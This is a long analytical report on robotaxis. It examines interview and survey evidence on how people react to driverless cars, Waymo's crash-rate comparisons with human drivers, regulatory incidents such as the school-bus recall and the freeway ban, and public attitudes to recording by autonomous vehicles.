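The two sources agree most closely in their complaints about stuck cars. More than half of the interviewees had seen one, and blocked traffic was the most common specific fault in Nordhoff's hand count of the San Francisco comments. Near misses stand out much less. At least one of the eight cases did not involve a driverless car. In that case, a Tesla on driver assistance ran into the back of the participant's car on a freeway while the Tesla's driver was asleep. Tesla also dominated the news stories that made people nervous, which reflects the same confusion between Level 2 and Level 4 that may affect the AAA polls.

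Interviewees often mentioned the lack of communication, and 25 said the cars gave no clear sign of having understood them. But the interviewers asked repeatedly about eye contact, gestures and external displays, so their answers are weak evidence of how much the problem bothers people. Sixteen thought displays were unnecessary because the cars drove so carefully.

The most common change in behaviour was caution. Seventeen people let the car go first, and 15 kept further away from it. One pedestrian stopped and waited in the dark when a robotaxi approached because he didn't want to be hit.

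Some people came to expect the cars to yield to them. One driver said it was easy to merge in front of a "robot car" because it would always give way. A pedestrian made a game of stepping off the kerb at the last second to force the cars to stop. A cyclist rode more and more slowly in front of a Cruise car until it stopped. Ten people said they sped up to overtake the cars, and some drivers resented being stuck behind one that kept to the speed limit.

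The driver who merged in front of robotaxis also rode in them. She said that on one rush-hour trip her robotaxi kept starting and stopping because it could not merge, and that she was frustrated that she could do nothing about it. Drivers who merge in front of robotaxis, as she did, may be part of the cause. Companies could make the cars more assertive, but people who have learned that a robotaxi always stops would then be in more danger.

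Nordhoff and colleagues found that people who trusted the cars were more likely to take advantage of them, and people who distrusted them were more likely to keep their distance. This fits the Heartbeat survey, in which riders were more willing than non-riders to step out in front of an AV. The statistical evidence is weak, though, because the study has more than 50 themes. Fifty themes make 1,225 pairs, so about 60 pairs would look related by chance at the usual one-in-20 threshold.

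Ten people said they got less angry around robotaxis because there was nobody in the car to be angry with, but 17 said they got more frustrated, especially when a car was stuck or hesitated at a junction.

Privacy is not among the themes that at least five people raised. The interview questions were about meeting the cars in traffic and communicating with them, so they can't show whether people minded the cameras.

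### The power cut of December 2025

The worst episode of blocked streets came after the interviews. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing, and traffic backed up behind them. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

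The cars were programmed to treat a dead traffic light as a stop sign, as California law requires. Waymo said that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many arrived at once that a backlog formed. Cars that would normally have waited a few seconds stood in the road for much longer.

Remote assistance works well when requests arrive one by one, but in a power cut they all arrive together, and the average number of requests per mile doesn't show how long the queue will get. Human drivers also made mistakes at dark junctions that night, but each decided alone when to go, so one driver's delay didn't hold up the rest. A commenter had described the basic fault to the commission in 2023, writing that the cars "simply stop" in situations nobody has programmed them for. At that time a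 stop usually involved one car and one bus, but by late 2025 Waymo had a much larger fleet, and a single event could stop many cars at once.

Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. The commission, which had opened a new proceeding on rules for AV passenger services, asked in January 2026 how the stalled cars had affected police, fire and other emergency services. SFMTA (2026) replied in February on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency management departments.

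State law has also changed since 2023, when several commenters complained that nobody could ticket a driverless car. The commission had said that local police could enforce traffic law, but Californian tickets for moving violations went to a driver, and these cars had none. Since July 2026, a law passed in 2024 has allowed police to issue a notice to the company, which must report it to the DMV. Emergency officials can also order a company to keep its fleet out of an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars away. This addresses part of the fire department's complaint, although a car that has already stalled across a junction may be unable to move.

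## Waymo's crash record and how far it answers the safety worries

In 2023 California's regulators had no data for comparing AVs with human drivers. Waymo has since built up the largest published record of driverless driving. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, including 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area and 67.1 million in Los Angeles, with the rest in Austin and Atlanta. According to Waymo, average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had 841 more crashes that injured somebody. Waymo therefore had roughly 180 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the 1,020 or so expected of human drivers. By the same comparison, it had about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the 58 expected of human drivers.

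These totals include every crash in which a moving Waymo car hit something or was hit, regardless of fault. The Waymo figures are counts, but the 1,020 and the 58 are estimates of hypothetical crashes, so the comparison is only as reliable as the method used to estimate them.

### How to build a human benchmark

The human benchmark is the crash rate of human drivers in conditions like those the AV drives in. Crash totals are misleading when a fleet is growing, so the comparison needs a rate. Enrico (2026) reported in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled while its crash rate per mile fell.

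A fair comparison between Waymo and human drivers must first match crashes by severity. Waymo must report even minor damage to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, while human drivers often don't report a scraped bumper to anyone. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with other vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Comparing all of Waymo's reports with all police reports would therefore make the AVs look much worse than they are. Waymo's researchers compare only crashes with an injury, an airbag deployment, or a death or serious injury, which both sets of records capture fairly well.

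The comparison also has to cover the same places and types of road. The researchers take human crashes from state police records, and human mileage from state traffic estimates, for the counties where Waymo operates. They count only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. Then they weight the human crash rate by where Waymo drives, because crashes are more common in dense districts. Suppose people have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If Waymo drives 80% of its miles downtown and the rest in the suburbs, its benchmark is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2, or 5.2 crashes per million miles, even if the average for the whole city is 3.

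A fair comparison with human drivers also requires counting crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. An AV company counts every crash its own cars are in, so its rate is crashed vehicles per mile. In this example, comparing that rate with human crashes per mile would make an equally safe AV look twice as dangerous. US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

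The last step corrects for crashes that are never reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so the researchers scale the human rate up by nearly half. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 74% lower instead of 82%. The company admits that the national estimate may not fit every city. It makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, so the 95% figure doesn't depend on it.

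The benchmark still doesn't adjust for time of day. People crash more per mile late at night, so the comparison makes Waymo look worse than it should if its cars do a larger share of their driving at night than other cars do, and better if they do a smaller share. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues tried to correct this for Waymo in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, using a new source of mileage data.

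### Pedestrians, cyclists and intersections

Waymo's reductions vary a lot by type of crash. The table covers crashes that injured somebody. The 95% ranges are exact Poisson intervals, a standard calculation for rare events, based on Waymo's counts. They leave out uncertainty in the human figure, so the real uncertainty is somewhat wider.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
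| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94% to 98% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63% to 92% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90% to over 99% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36% to 58% |

Intersections account for nearly half of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoided. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), the latest peer-reviewed study on Waymo's list, covered 56.7 million miles to January 2025. Its largest reduction was also at intersections, where it found 96% fewer injury crashes (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). With nearly five times as many miles, the interval has since narrowed and the estimate has not changed, as one would expect of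 a real effect. The 2025 study found no crash type in which Waymo was significantly worse than human drivers.

For vulnerable road users, the evidence is good. In 271 million miles, seven crashes injured a pedestrian, though many San Franciscans described cars creeping towards them at crosswalks, which may have been frightening. The figures leave out near misses and cyclists who fall while swerving around a robotaxi, because the method counts a crash only if something touches the car. The figures for human drivers leave out the same incidents.

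Rear-end crashes improved least, and they make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. The AVs tend to be the ones that get hit. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined driverless crashes from all American operators and found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, another vehicle hit the AV about eight times as often as the AV hit the car in front. Among human drivers, the two are equally common. Abrupt braking by the AVs may cause some of these crashes, as critics might suspect, but Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found that other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they ran into human-driven ones.

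City results are less certain where few crashes would be expected. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and the Atlanta area because it had none in any of them. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about two over the same distance, and a fleet with the same crash rate as human drivers would have a roughly one in seven chance of having none. The Los Angeles result is much more convincing because human drivers would have had about ten.

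### An independent check

Waymo's researchers chose the method, and an obvious objection is that a company shouldn't assess its own safety record. Waymo replies that it uses the crash reports it must file with the government, publishes the data for anyone to download and has put its method through peer review. The best answer came in July 2026 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) summarises the work by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, who are on the institute's staff.

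The researchers collected the federal crash reports that AV companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and crashes in which the automation wasn't engaged. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Waymo's cars were in 89 of those crashes. In 64 of the 89, the car had no driver. Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same cities and years. Because of chance variation in so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

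The test puts Waymo at a disadvantage in one respect, because the researchers counted every Waymo crash that should have been reported but only the human crashes that were reported, and IIHS says around half of all crashes go unreported. It may favor Waymo in another respect, because the companies write the crash descriptions. When Jang had a language model read the same kind of reports, the model classified 20 of 112 crashes with an airbag deployment as too minor to report, and none of those 20 descriptions mentioned the airbag. The IIHS researchers avoided that mistake by counting any crash with an airbag deployment as reportable.

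An outside study by IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 35% fewer reportable crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, compared with 76% fewer in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but the two figures measure different crashes over different periods. Waymo also uses a very high human benchmark for the city, 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times the one for Phoenix. Streetsblog NYC (2026) suggests that differences in what counts as police-reportable may explain the smaller gain in the IIHS study. If San Francisco's police record fewer minor collisions than other forces, human drivers there look safer than they are. In Austin, IIHS found 4% more crashes than human drivers had, but over too few miles to mean much.

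### Whether the cars have driven far enough to say anything about deaths

People fear fatal crashes more than minor ones, but Waymo doesn't report deaths separately. The company says it hasn't driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison of death rates.

Suppose human drivers cause F deaths per mile, and that deaths occur independently of one another. If an AV is exactly as dangerous as a human, the probability that it drives n miles without a death is e^(−nF). To claim with confidence C that the AV is no worse, n must be large enough to make that probability no more than 1 − C. Solving for n gives:

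n = −ln(1 − C) / F

To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers, a fleet has to drive without a death for a distance in which human drivers would be expected to have about three (−ln(0.05) ≈ 3.0). *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US traffic death rate at about 1.34 per 100 million miles in 2022, and between 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014. At 1.34, the fleet would need 224 million miles without a death. The rate has fallen since 2022, so 1.1 is probably the better guide, and at that rate the fleet would need 272 million. Waymo had driven 271.3 million by June.

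But the formula works only if nobody has died, and two people have. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped cars, one of them an empty Waymo, killing a man. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo car, was then struck by another car and died. Neither robotaxi seems to have been at fault, but the human death rate also includes crashes in which a driver was blameless. With two deaths, the number in the formula rises from 3.0 to about 6.3, and the fleet needs about 572 million miles at the lower rate. Waymo had driven just over 220 million miles by March 2026, Quartz (2026) reported, and added about 50 million in the next three months. At that pace it would reach 572 million around the end of 2027, if nobody else dies in a crash involving one of its cars.

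This is a rough test. The national rate includes rural highways, and Waymo argues against using national averages because crash risk varies widely from place to place. The national rate also counts deaths, whereas Waymo's method would count vehicles in fatal crashes. That rate is higher, so the cars would need to drive fewer miles to pass. Passing would show only that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers, and proving that they are, say, 20% less deadly would take far longer.

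Serious injuries are the best substitute for data on deaths for now. Waymo had 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58, so the reduction in deaths and serious injuries is probably between 85% and 99%. A fleet with so few serious crashes is unlikely to have an ordinary number of fatal ones, but it's possible. Software could avoid nearly all the usual crashes and still fail catastrophically in some rare situation, as when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian after another driver had hit her. In Waymo's simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them and 82% when it replaced the other driver, but simulating crashes that people have already had can't reveal new kinds of crashes.

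### Roads, weather and empty seats

Waymo's cars drive on streets that the company has mapped, in cities with hardly any snow. It's fair to compare them with people driving on the same streets, but the result applies only to such places. Rain can still be a problem. Waymo suspended its Atlanta service because the cars couldn't handle floods, according to a headline linked from Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Londoners also can't learn much from the figures about how the cars would handle narrow streets and left-hand traffic. Neither study covers freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

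Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, because a robotaxi with no one in it can't injure its own passengers. Nearly half of Waymo's California miles are empty, by Hubbard's figures. In Jang's sample, 28% of driverless crashes injured somebody, compared with 66% of human ones. When Jang left out the empty AVs, the driverless figure rose to 44%, so empty seats explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo points out that airbags go off whether or not anyone is sitting behind them, and crashes with an airbag deployment fell by 82%, as much as injury crashes did. This reply is convincing, at least for crashes hard enough to set off an airbag.

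The empty miles also matter because they add traffic. If 48% of Waymo's miles carry no passenger, its rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles rises to about 1.3 when all its crashes are divided by passenger miles alone. That is still only about a third of the human rate, and the comparison is harsh on Waymo because taxis with drivers also cruise empty.

### The average driver as a standard

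The human benchmark includes drunk, exhausted and distracted drivers. Streetsblog NYC, which covers street safety from the viewpoint of pedestrians and cyclists, calls it too low a bar. A person who takes a robotaxi might otherwise have ridden with a sober taxi driver or on a bus, and nobody has shown that the robotaxi is safer than either. Waymo says it can't calculate crash rates for taxi drivers or sober drivers because no public data give their miles and crashes.

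Insurance claims provide a partial answer to the safety worries. A study with the reinsurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles found that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars. The two figures are close even though newer cars have better safety equipment and possibly more careful owners.

Part of the debate is about how safe the public should expect AVs to be. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, head of an association of state highway safety officials, complains that people expect AVs to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher who works on JD Power's surveys, wants a much higher standard before the fleets expand. "It's gotta be magnitudes safer," he told Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its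 robotaxis crash far less than humans*. An order of magnitude would be a 90% reduction. Waymo's record exceeds that for pedestrians, intersections and serious injuries, but not for injury crashes overall.

Reimer also doubts how much can be learned about today's cars from old miles, because the software and the vehicles keep changing. Waymo replies that researchers routinely pool different versions when they study safety equipment, and that most of its miles are recent. Pooling can still hide a bad update, because a fault introduced last month would barely show in a record of 271 million miles. The record is therefore better evidence of the cars' past safety than of the next version's.

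### School buses, freeways and recalls

The worst news about Waymo in late 2026 was about its cars passing stopped school buses, and it involved almost no crashes. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, since a child may be about to cross. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) describes a fault that let a car slow or stop for the bus and then drive past it anyway. Schools in Austin logged 19 violations and schools in Atlanta logged six, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026).

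Waymo filed a software recall on 10 December 2025. Such a recall is mostly a legal step, in which the company updates the cars remotely and they stay in service. Wilson's *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (2026) reported that the recall covered 3,067 cars, and Waymo said it had finished the update on 17 November. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reported, from the agency's filing, that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA counted happened after the update. The filing doesn't disclose how many there were.

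Most of the incidents came after the update, so the problem persisted, but the update may still have helped because the fleet was driving far more by then. Waymo says that it has received no school bus citations since March, and its recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and comparing them with Waymo would require a rate per bus for each. Still, parents who see a robotaxi drive past the stop arm have a reasonable complaint that a low crash rate doesn't answer.

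Other federal cases did involve collisions. In May 2025 Waymo recalled about 1,200 cars whose software could steer them into gates, chains and similar barriers. In January 2026 one of its cars hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. The child had run into the road from behind a parked vehicle, and Waymo said the car had braked hard before it hit her.

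As with the school buses, Waymo's correction did not stop the problem on freeways. Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. The service stopped for the summer in May 2026, when the state restricted it because the cars had driven into construction zones. Waymo changed the software before it put the cars back. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Separately, another in San Francisco tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Sataua reports that Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in every market, and that it said nobody had been hurt and nothing had been hit.

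Construction workers and police officers on a freeway have little protection, so the regulator was right not to wait for an injury. The same reasoning applies to the San Francisco fire chief's complaint that robotaxis get in her crews' way. Waymo says its crash figures cover the risk of stopping in the road because they include any collision with a stopped car, but they don't include the delay to an ambulance behind it. Measuring that delay would require counting the stops and recording how long each one lasted. This would probably do more to address the fire department's concern than another 100 million miles without a serious crash.

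Like the failures during the December power cut, these happen where a person or a temporary sign overrides the normal rules of the road. Such situations are rare enough that they barely affect the crash rate. Experts who worried about edge cases predicted roughly this, though so far the failures have mostly led to traffic violations and blocked streets, with few injuries.

### What other operators disclose

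Waymo's results can't be applied to other companies' cars. AV operators must report crashes to NHTSA, but they don't have to report how many miles they drive or whether a person was at the wheel. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, and according to IIHS the other companies don't. The IIHS researchers found 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, but could not calculate a crash rate for either without mileage figures.

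Tesla's occasional announcements aren't enough to judge how safe its robotaxis are. By September 2026 the robotaxis had driven one million miles without a monitor. Over that distance, human drivers would average about 0.01 deaths and, at the rate in Waymo's benchmark for Austin, about three injury crashes. Even a million miles without a death or injury crash would therefore be weak evidence of how Tesla's cars compare with human drivers or with Waymo's cars.

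Jang was able to include every operator without knowing the mileage by studying what kinds of crashes the cars have rather than how often they crash. Of 2,450 crashes between 2021 and 2026, Jang compared the 828 from before 2025 with a national sample of police-reported crashes. Single-vehicle crashes, and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. That fits Waymo's results at intersections. But a company whose cars crashed ten times as often as people, with the same mix of crash types, would look the same in this analysis.

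The federal forms are also easy to misread. For a car with nobody aboard, Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver, while Cruise always entered a remote operator. A researcher who searched only for "None" would find 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies. Towing is a poor measure of damage, because companies often tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. The forms recorded 791 crashes in which only the AV needed a tow and 159 in which the other vehicle did.

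David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion, and his institute wants a national one that collects crash and mileage data in a standard form. Its researchers had to read hundreds of crash descriptions by hand, which they call unsustainable as fleets grow. Jang's language model read such descriptions automatically but identified the type of crash correctly only 74% of the time. It also tended to follow the company's account. The damage showed that the AV had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of them that way.

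## What people will let the cars record: surveys and interviews

The big American polls hardly asked about privacy, and fewer than one in ten of the people who wrote to California's regulators about robotaxis mentioned it. Researchers who ask about it directly find much more unease. In one of the first such studies, *Self-driving cars and data collection*, Bloom, Tan and colleagues (2017) surveyed 302 people online. Respondents rated how likely they thought various uses of sensor data were and how comfortable they were with each. Some scenarios described primary uses, such as capturing images for navigation. Others described secondary uses, in which somebody combines and analyses the images to recognise, identify or track people and their vehicles.

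Most respondents rightly believed that AVs can gather detailed information about their surroundings and analyse it to drive. Fewer than half thought that secondary uses, such as identifying passers-by, were likely, and people were less comfortable with these than with the primary uses. This may partly explain the lack of complaints elsewhere, since someone who assumes that the cars will never identify passers-by has no reason to complain to a regulator. But the cameras already capture faces, so a company that keeps the video could run facial recognition software on it months later.

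In Bloom and colleagues' survey, 54% of respondents also said they would spend over five minutes in an online system to opt out of identifiable data collection. Asking about time is better than asking for a rating because it shows how much effort people say they would make to act on their objection. But the question was hypothetical, and the survey had just described how the cars might track people.

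Before Google launched Street View in Germany in 2010, it let people there ask to have their homes blurred. About 244,000 households did so, roughly 3% of households in the 20 cities covered. Blurring a house is different from hiding a face, and some people probably never heard of the offer. Still, far fewer than 54% of people would probably actually opt out of AV data collection.

Opting out would also be awkward for pedestrians, because a company would have to keep a photograph of anyone who opted out to recognise them and leave them out of its footage. Blurring every face in stored video avoids this problem and also protects people who never opt out.

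### What people know about the recording

In early 2022, Pattinson, Ten Holter and colleagues surveyed 317 paid respondents in the UK, recruited through Prolific, for *I can do anything with my AV data* (2024). Most knew that an AV may record the car's location (80%) and its braking and acceleration (75%). Fewer knew that it may film outside the car (62%) or record audio and video inside (38%). A third knew that it may log which doors open and which seats people use.

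More than a third of these people did not know that AVs may film the street, the kind of recording that affects the most people. The figure would probably be lower in San Francisco today, since hardly anyone in Britain had encountered an AV in 2022. But pedestrians who know about the cameras may still not know what a company could learn from the footage.

Cai and Xiong (2022), in *Effects of Knowledge and Experience on Privacy Decision-Making*, tested the effects of that kind of knowledge. In August 2020 they recruited American car owners through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and analysed the answers of 381 of them. Participants read about eight services a connected AV might offer. For each service, two of the three groups also got a list of things a company might infer from the data, mixed with a few it could not. For example, photographs of the road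 can show where a driver goes and how often, and may hint at income. A playlist can give clues to mood and personality.

People who got no feedback on their answers scored 65.5% on average. Across both groups, scores were lower for data the car collects for convenience, such as playlists, than for data it collects for safety. People seem to expect cameras, more than music apps, to reveal things about them.

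### Safety, convenience and advertising

People's willingness to share data depends heavily on its purpose. Cai and Xiong designed four services for safety or security, such as photographing nearby vehicles to predict where they will go, and four for convenience, such as recommending music. Participants weighed each service's benefits against its privacy risks on a five-point scale, then decided whether to share the data. They agreed 81.3% of the time when the purpose was safety or security and 57.7% of the time when it was convenience.

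Some of the safety data is hard to withhold because a car can't drive itself without photographing other vehicles, so refusing amounts to not wanting the car. Two of the four safety services also recorded pedestrians, cyclists or other vehicles, so car owners were deciding whether to share pictures of other people, who might have answered differently.

The British respondents drew similar lines.

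| Proposal in the survey by Pattinson and colleagues | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Record data that insurers can use to investigate accidents | 95% agreed |
| Let the police use the data after an incident involving the vehicle | 94% agreed |
| Let the police use the data for other crimes | 75% agreed |
| Record how other road users behave, such as cyclists | 83% agreed |
| Record pedestrians and others on the pavement | 63% agreed |
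| Record video inside the car | 56% disagreed |
| Record conversations in the car | 79% disagreed |
| Use the data commercially, for example in advertising | 74% disagreed |

About 70% of these respondents called data recorders a potential threat to privacy, and the same share called them an indirect method of surveillance, but 75% expected them to make vehicles safer. Their acceptance of recording for crash investigations comes close to informed consent, because most saw a privacy risk and accepted it for a benefit they could name.

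Advertising was different, and asking for permission did not make it much more acceptable. Only 27% thought companies could pass on personal data for advertising if the driver agreed. If the data was aggregated and anonymous, 66% accepted it with the driver's agreement. Pattinson and colleagues suggest that people don't necessarily feel protected by data protection law or a contract that asks for permission, and Londoners surveyed in 2026 also had little trust in companies to handle their data. In each of these questions, the driver or operator gives permission, although the recording may show somebody else.

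Three in four respondents would let the police use AV data for crimes that had nothing to do with the vehicle. The question included no limits, such as a warrant requirement. It was also hypothetical in 2022, but police in California have since obtained robotaxi video. People may agree more readily if they imagine the police catching a burglar than if they imagine them identifying everyone who walked to a protest.

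People minded recording more inside the car than outside. About half (48%) would be comfortable riding in an AV with a video recorder, compared with 66% who would be comfortable cycling near one. Four in five objected to travelling in a car that could record conversations at any time, but 64% would be happy with one that recorded them only at their request.

Pattinson and colleagues conclude that vulnerable road users are willing to let the cars record them. Their data do not fully support this, because they asked a cross-section of the public to imagine being a cyclist, a motorcyclist or a horse-rider, and few Britons ride horses on roads. Someone who imagines cycling past an AV may think mainly of a crash, in which the footage would be useful evidence. Someone who cycles past the same fleet every morning might think more about the record of her commute.

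After a near miss, 84% of respondents thought the driver or operator should get all the recorded data about it, but only 50% thought everyone involved should, which would include a cyclist the car nearly hit. Yet 86% said that trust in AVs depends on being able to find the cause of an incident.

International rules require much less recording than these respondents expect. United Nations regulations cover two devices, neither of which records audio or video. An event data recorder stores details such as speed, steering and airbag warnings from just before and during a crash. A second recorder, for cars with automated lane keeping, continuously logs events such as the system switching on or off or a person overriding it. Manufacturers may store video, but these regulations don't require them to keep it for accident investigators. Investigators may therefore have to rely on the company for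 footage, as California's regulators did after the Cruise crash in 2023.

### Which groups worry more

Lee and Hess (2022), in *Public concerns and connected and automated vehicles*, compared worries about safety, privacy and data security across social groups in the United States. They surveyed 914 adults through Mechanical Turk, with one question on each subject. Of these adults, 33% said they would feel unsafe riding in a car with no driver, 56% were concerned that IT companies might collect information about where they drive, and 57% were concerned that somebody might hack their car.

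The two questions were too different to show that privacy worries people more than safety. The safety question was about a driverless car, while the privacy question was about the respondent's own internet-connected car and mentioned neither automation nor cameras. The privacy answers show how drivers feel about location tracking, but they are weak evidence of how pedestrians feel about being filmed.

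Lee and Hess also warn that the overall shares don't apply to the whole country, because Mechanical Turk users are not typical of it. Of their respondents, 57% were men and 60% had a bachelor's degree. Comparisons between groups within the sample are more useful. The table gives one group's odds of choosing a more worried answer relative to another's, with the other traits held fixed. A dash means the difference was not statistically significant.

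| Group | Compared with | Riding driverless | Location data | Hacking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women | Men | 1.43 | – | – |
| Over 60 | Aged 21 to 30 | 2.24 | – | – |
| Non-white | White | 1.42 | – | 1.74 |
| Hispanic | Non-Hispanic | 0.45 | 1.78 | – |
| Rural | Urban | 1.54 | – | – |
| Suburban | Urban | 1.52 | – | – |
| Income over $100,000 | Income under $50,000 | – | – | 0.52 |
| Liberal | Conservative | – | 0.55 | 0.55 |
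| Moderate | Conservative | – | 0.62 | 0.65 |

Odds ratios can make differences look larger than they are. If two in three conservatives worried about location data, their odds of worrying would be 2 to 1. An odds ratio of 0.55 would make the odds for liberals 1.1 to 1, meaning that about 52% of them worried.

Lee and Hess expected women, older people, the better educated and the better paid to worry more about privacy, but none of the four predictions held. Women and older people did worry more about safety. The analysis tests 48 differences, so two or three would look significant by chance. The political gap over location data is unlikely to be one of them (p < 0.001). The Hispanic result is less certain because it is based on 63 people.

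Lee and Hess's explanations are guesses, which they leave to future research. They link conservatives' concern to fear of government access to data, but the question referred to IT companies, so dislike of those companies might explain it equally well. They suggest that immigration status may matter to Hispanic respondents, and that racial profiling by the police may explain the worries of non-white respondents. If so, these respondents fear what the authorities might do with the data, which the survey did not cover.

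Lee and Hess also argue that a campaign for safer AVs could win broad support because women and older people are spread across the parties. They think a campaign for privacy may be harder to build because the people most worried about data are conservatives and ethnic minorities, who have seldom worked together. The argument is plausible for the United States, though it would weaken if one widely reported misuse of street video alarmed everybody.

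Cai and Xiong found that people who regularly used both connected features and driver assistance agreed to share data for convenience 67.0% of the time, compared with 47.8% among people who rarely or never used either. Using these features may make people more relaxed about sharing data, but people who dislike sharing data may also avoid buying cars that have them.

### How owners and riders explain the recording

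Interviews with people who use the technology give a better idea of why many of them don't worry. Perry and Ammari (2026), in *Normalized Surveillance in the Datafied Car*, interviewed 16 American drivers, 12 of whom drove Teslas. The paper calls their cars autonomous vehicles, but most of the drivers were using Level 2 driver assistance, so their situation differs from a robotaxi passenger's, and even more from a pedestrian's.

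Only three of the 16 had specific privacy concerns about their cars. The others gave three main reasons for not worrying. Many trusted the manufacturer, including one who had read Tesla's privacy agreement and concluded that the company shared nothing with third parties. Ten thought the company needed the data to improve the software. Most said phones and websites had already taken their privacy. "I know all my information is out there somewhere," said one.

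Some drivers were unworried even though they were well informed. One knew that Tesla could learn where he shopped and ate, and that he could turn off location sharing on his phone but not in his car. He still thought the benefits far outweighed the drawbacks.

Other drivers accepted the recording to get a feature they wanted. To use the test version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, they had to allow the camera that watches the driver, a requirement one called "non-negotiable". A privacy researcher among the 16 was unhappy about the camera but agreed to it. She was also the one who worried about bystanders, because Tesla's Sentry Mode records people who come close to a parked car and she doubted that people understood this.

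According to Perry and Ammari, drivers often justified the cabin camera by saying that the car has to see, but that reasoning fits the outside cameras, while the cabin camera monitors the driver. Their comparison of trust in the outside sensors to a Trojan horse for this monitoring is too harsh, because there is a good safety reason for a car that needs supervision to check that the driver is awake and watching. That reason doesn't justify keeping the video or using it for something else.

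Robotaxi riders don't have to supervise the driving, but they too ride with cameras. Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, interviewed 18 riders in China in October and November 2025 and took 22 rides themselves. All the riders were between 19 and 29, and most had used Baidu's Apollo Go. The riders were typically indifferent to the recording. "There is no privacy anymore," one said, citing the cameras in shopping centres and the data that apps collect.

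Several riders found a robotaxi more private than a taxi. A human driver might listen to a conversation and remember it, whereas the car's recording felt discreet. One rider reasoned that nobody would pick out a single passenger from tens of terabytes of data a day. Software that can search video for a face or a phrase weakens that reasoning, because it can find a passenger without anyone watching all the footage.

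One man who had taken 20 to 30 robotaxi rides said he didn't mind the recording because he would never say anything private in the car. He also said he could not realistically opt out, even if he was uncomfortable with it. He may be at ease, but he has changed his behaviour because of the recording, and if he would speak openly in an ordinary taxi, he has lost some freedom.

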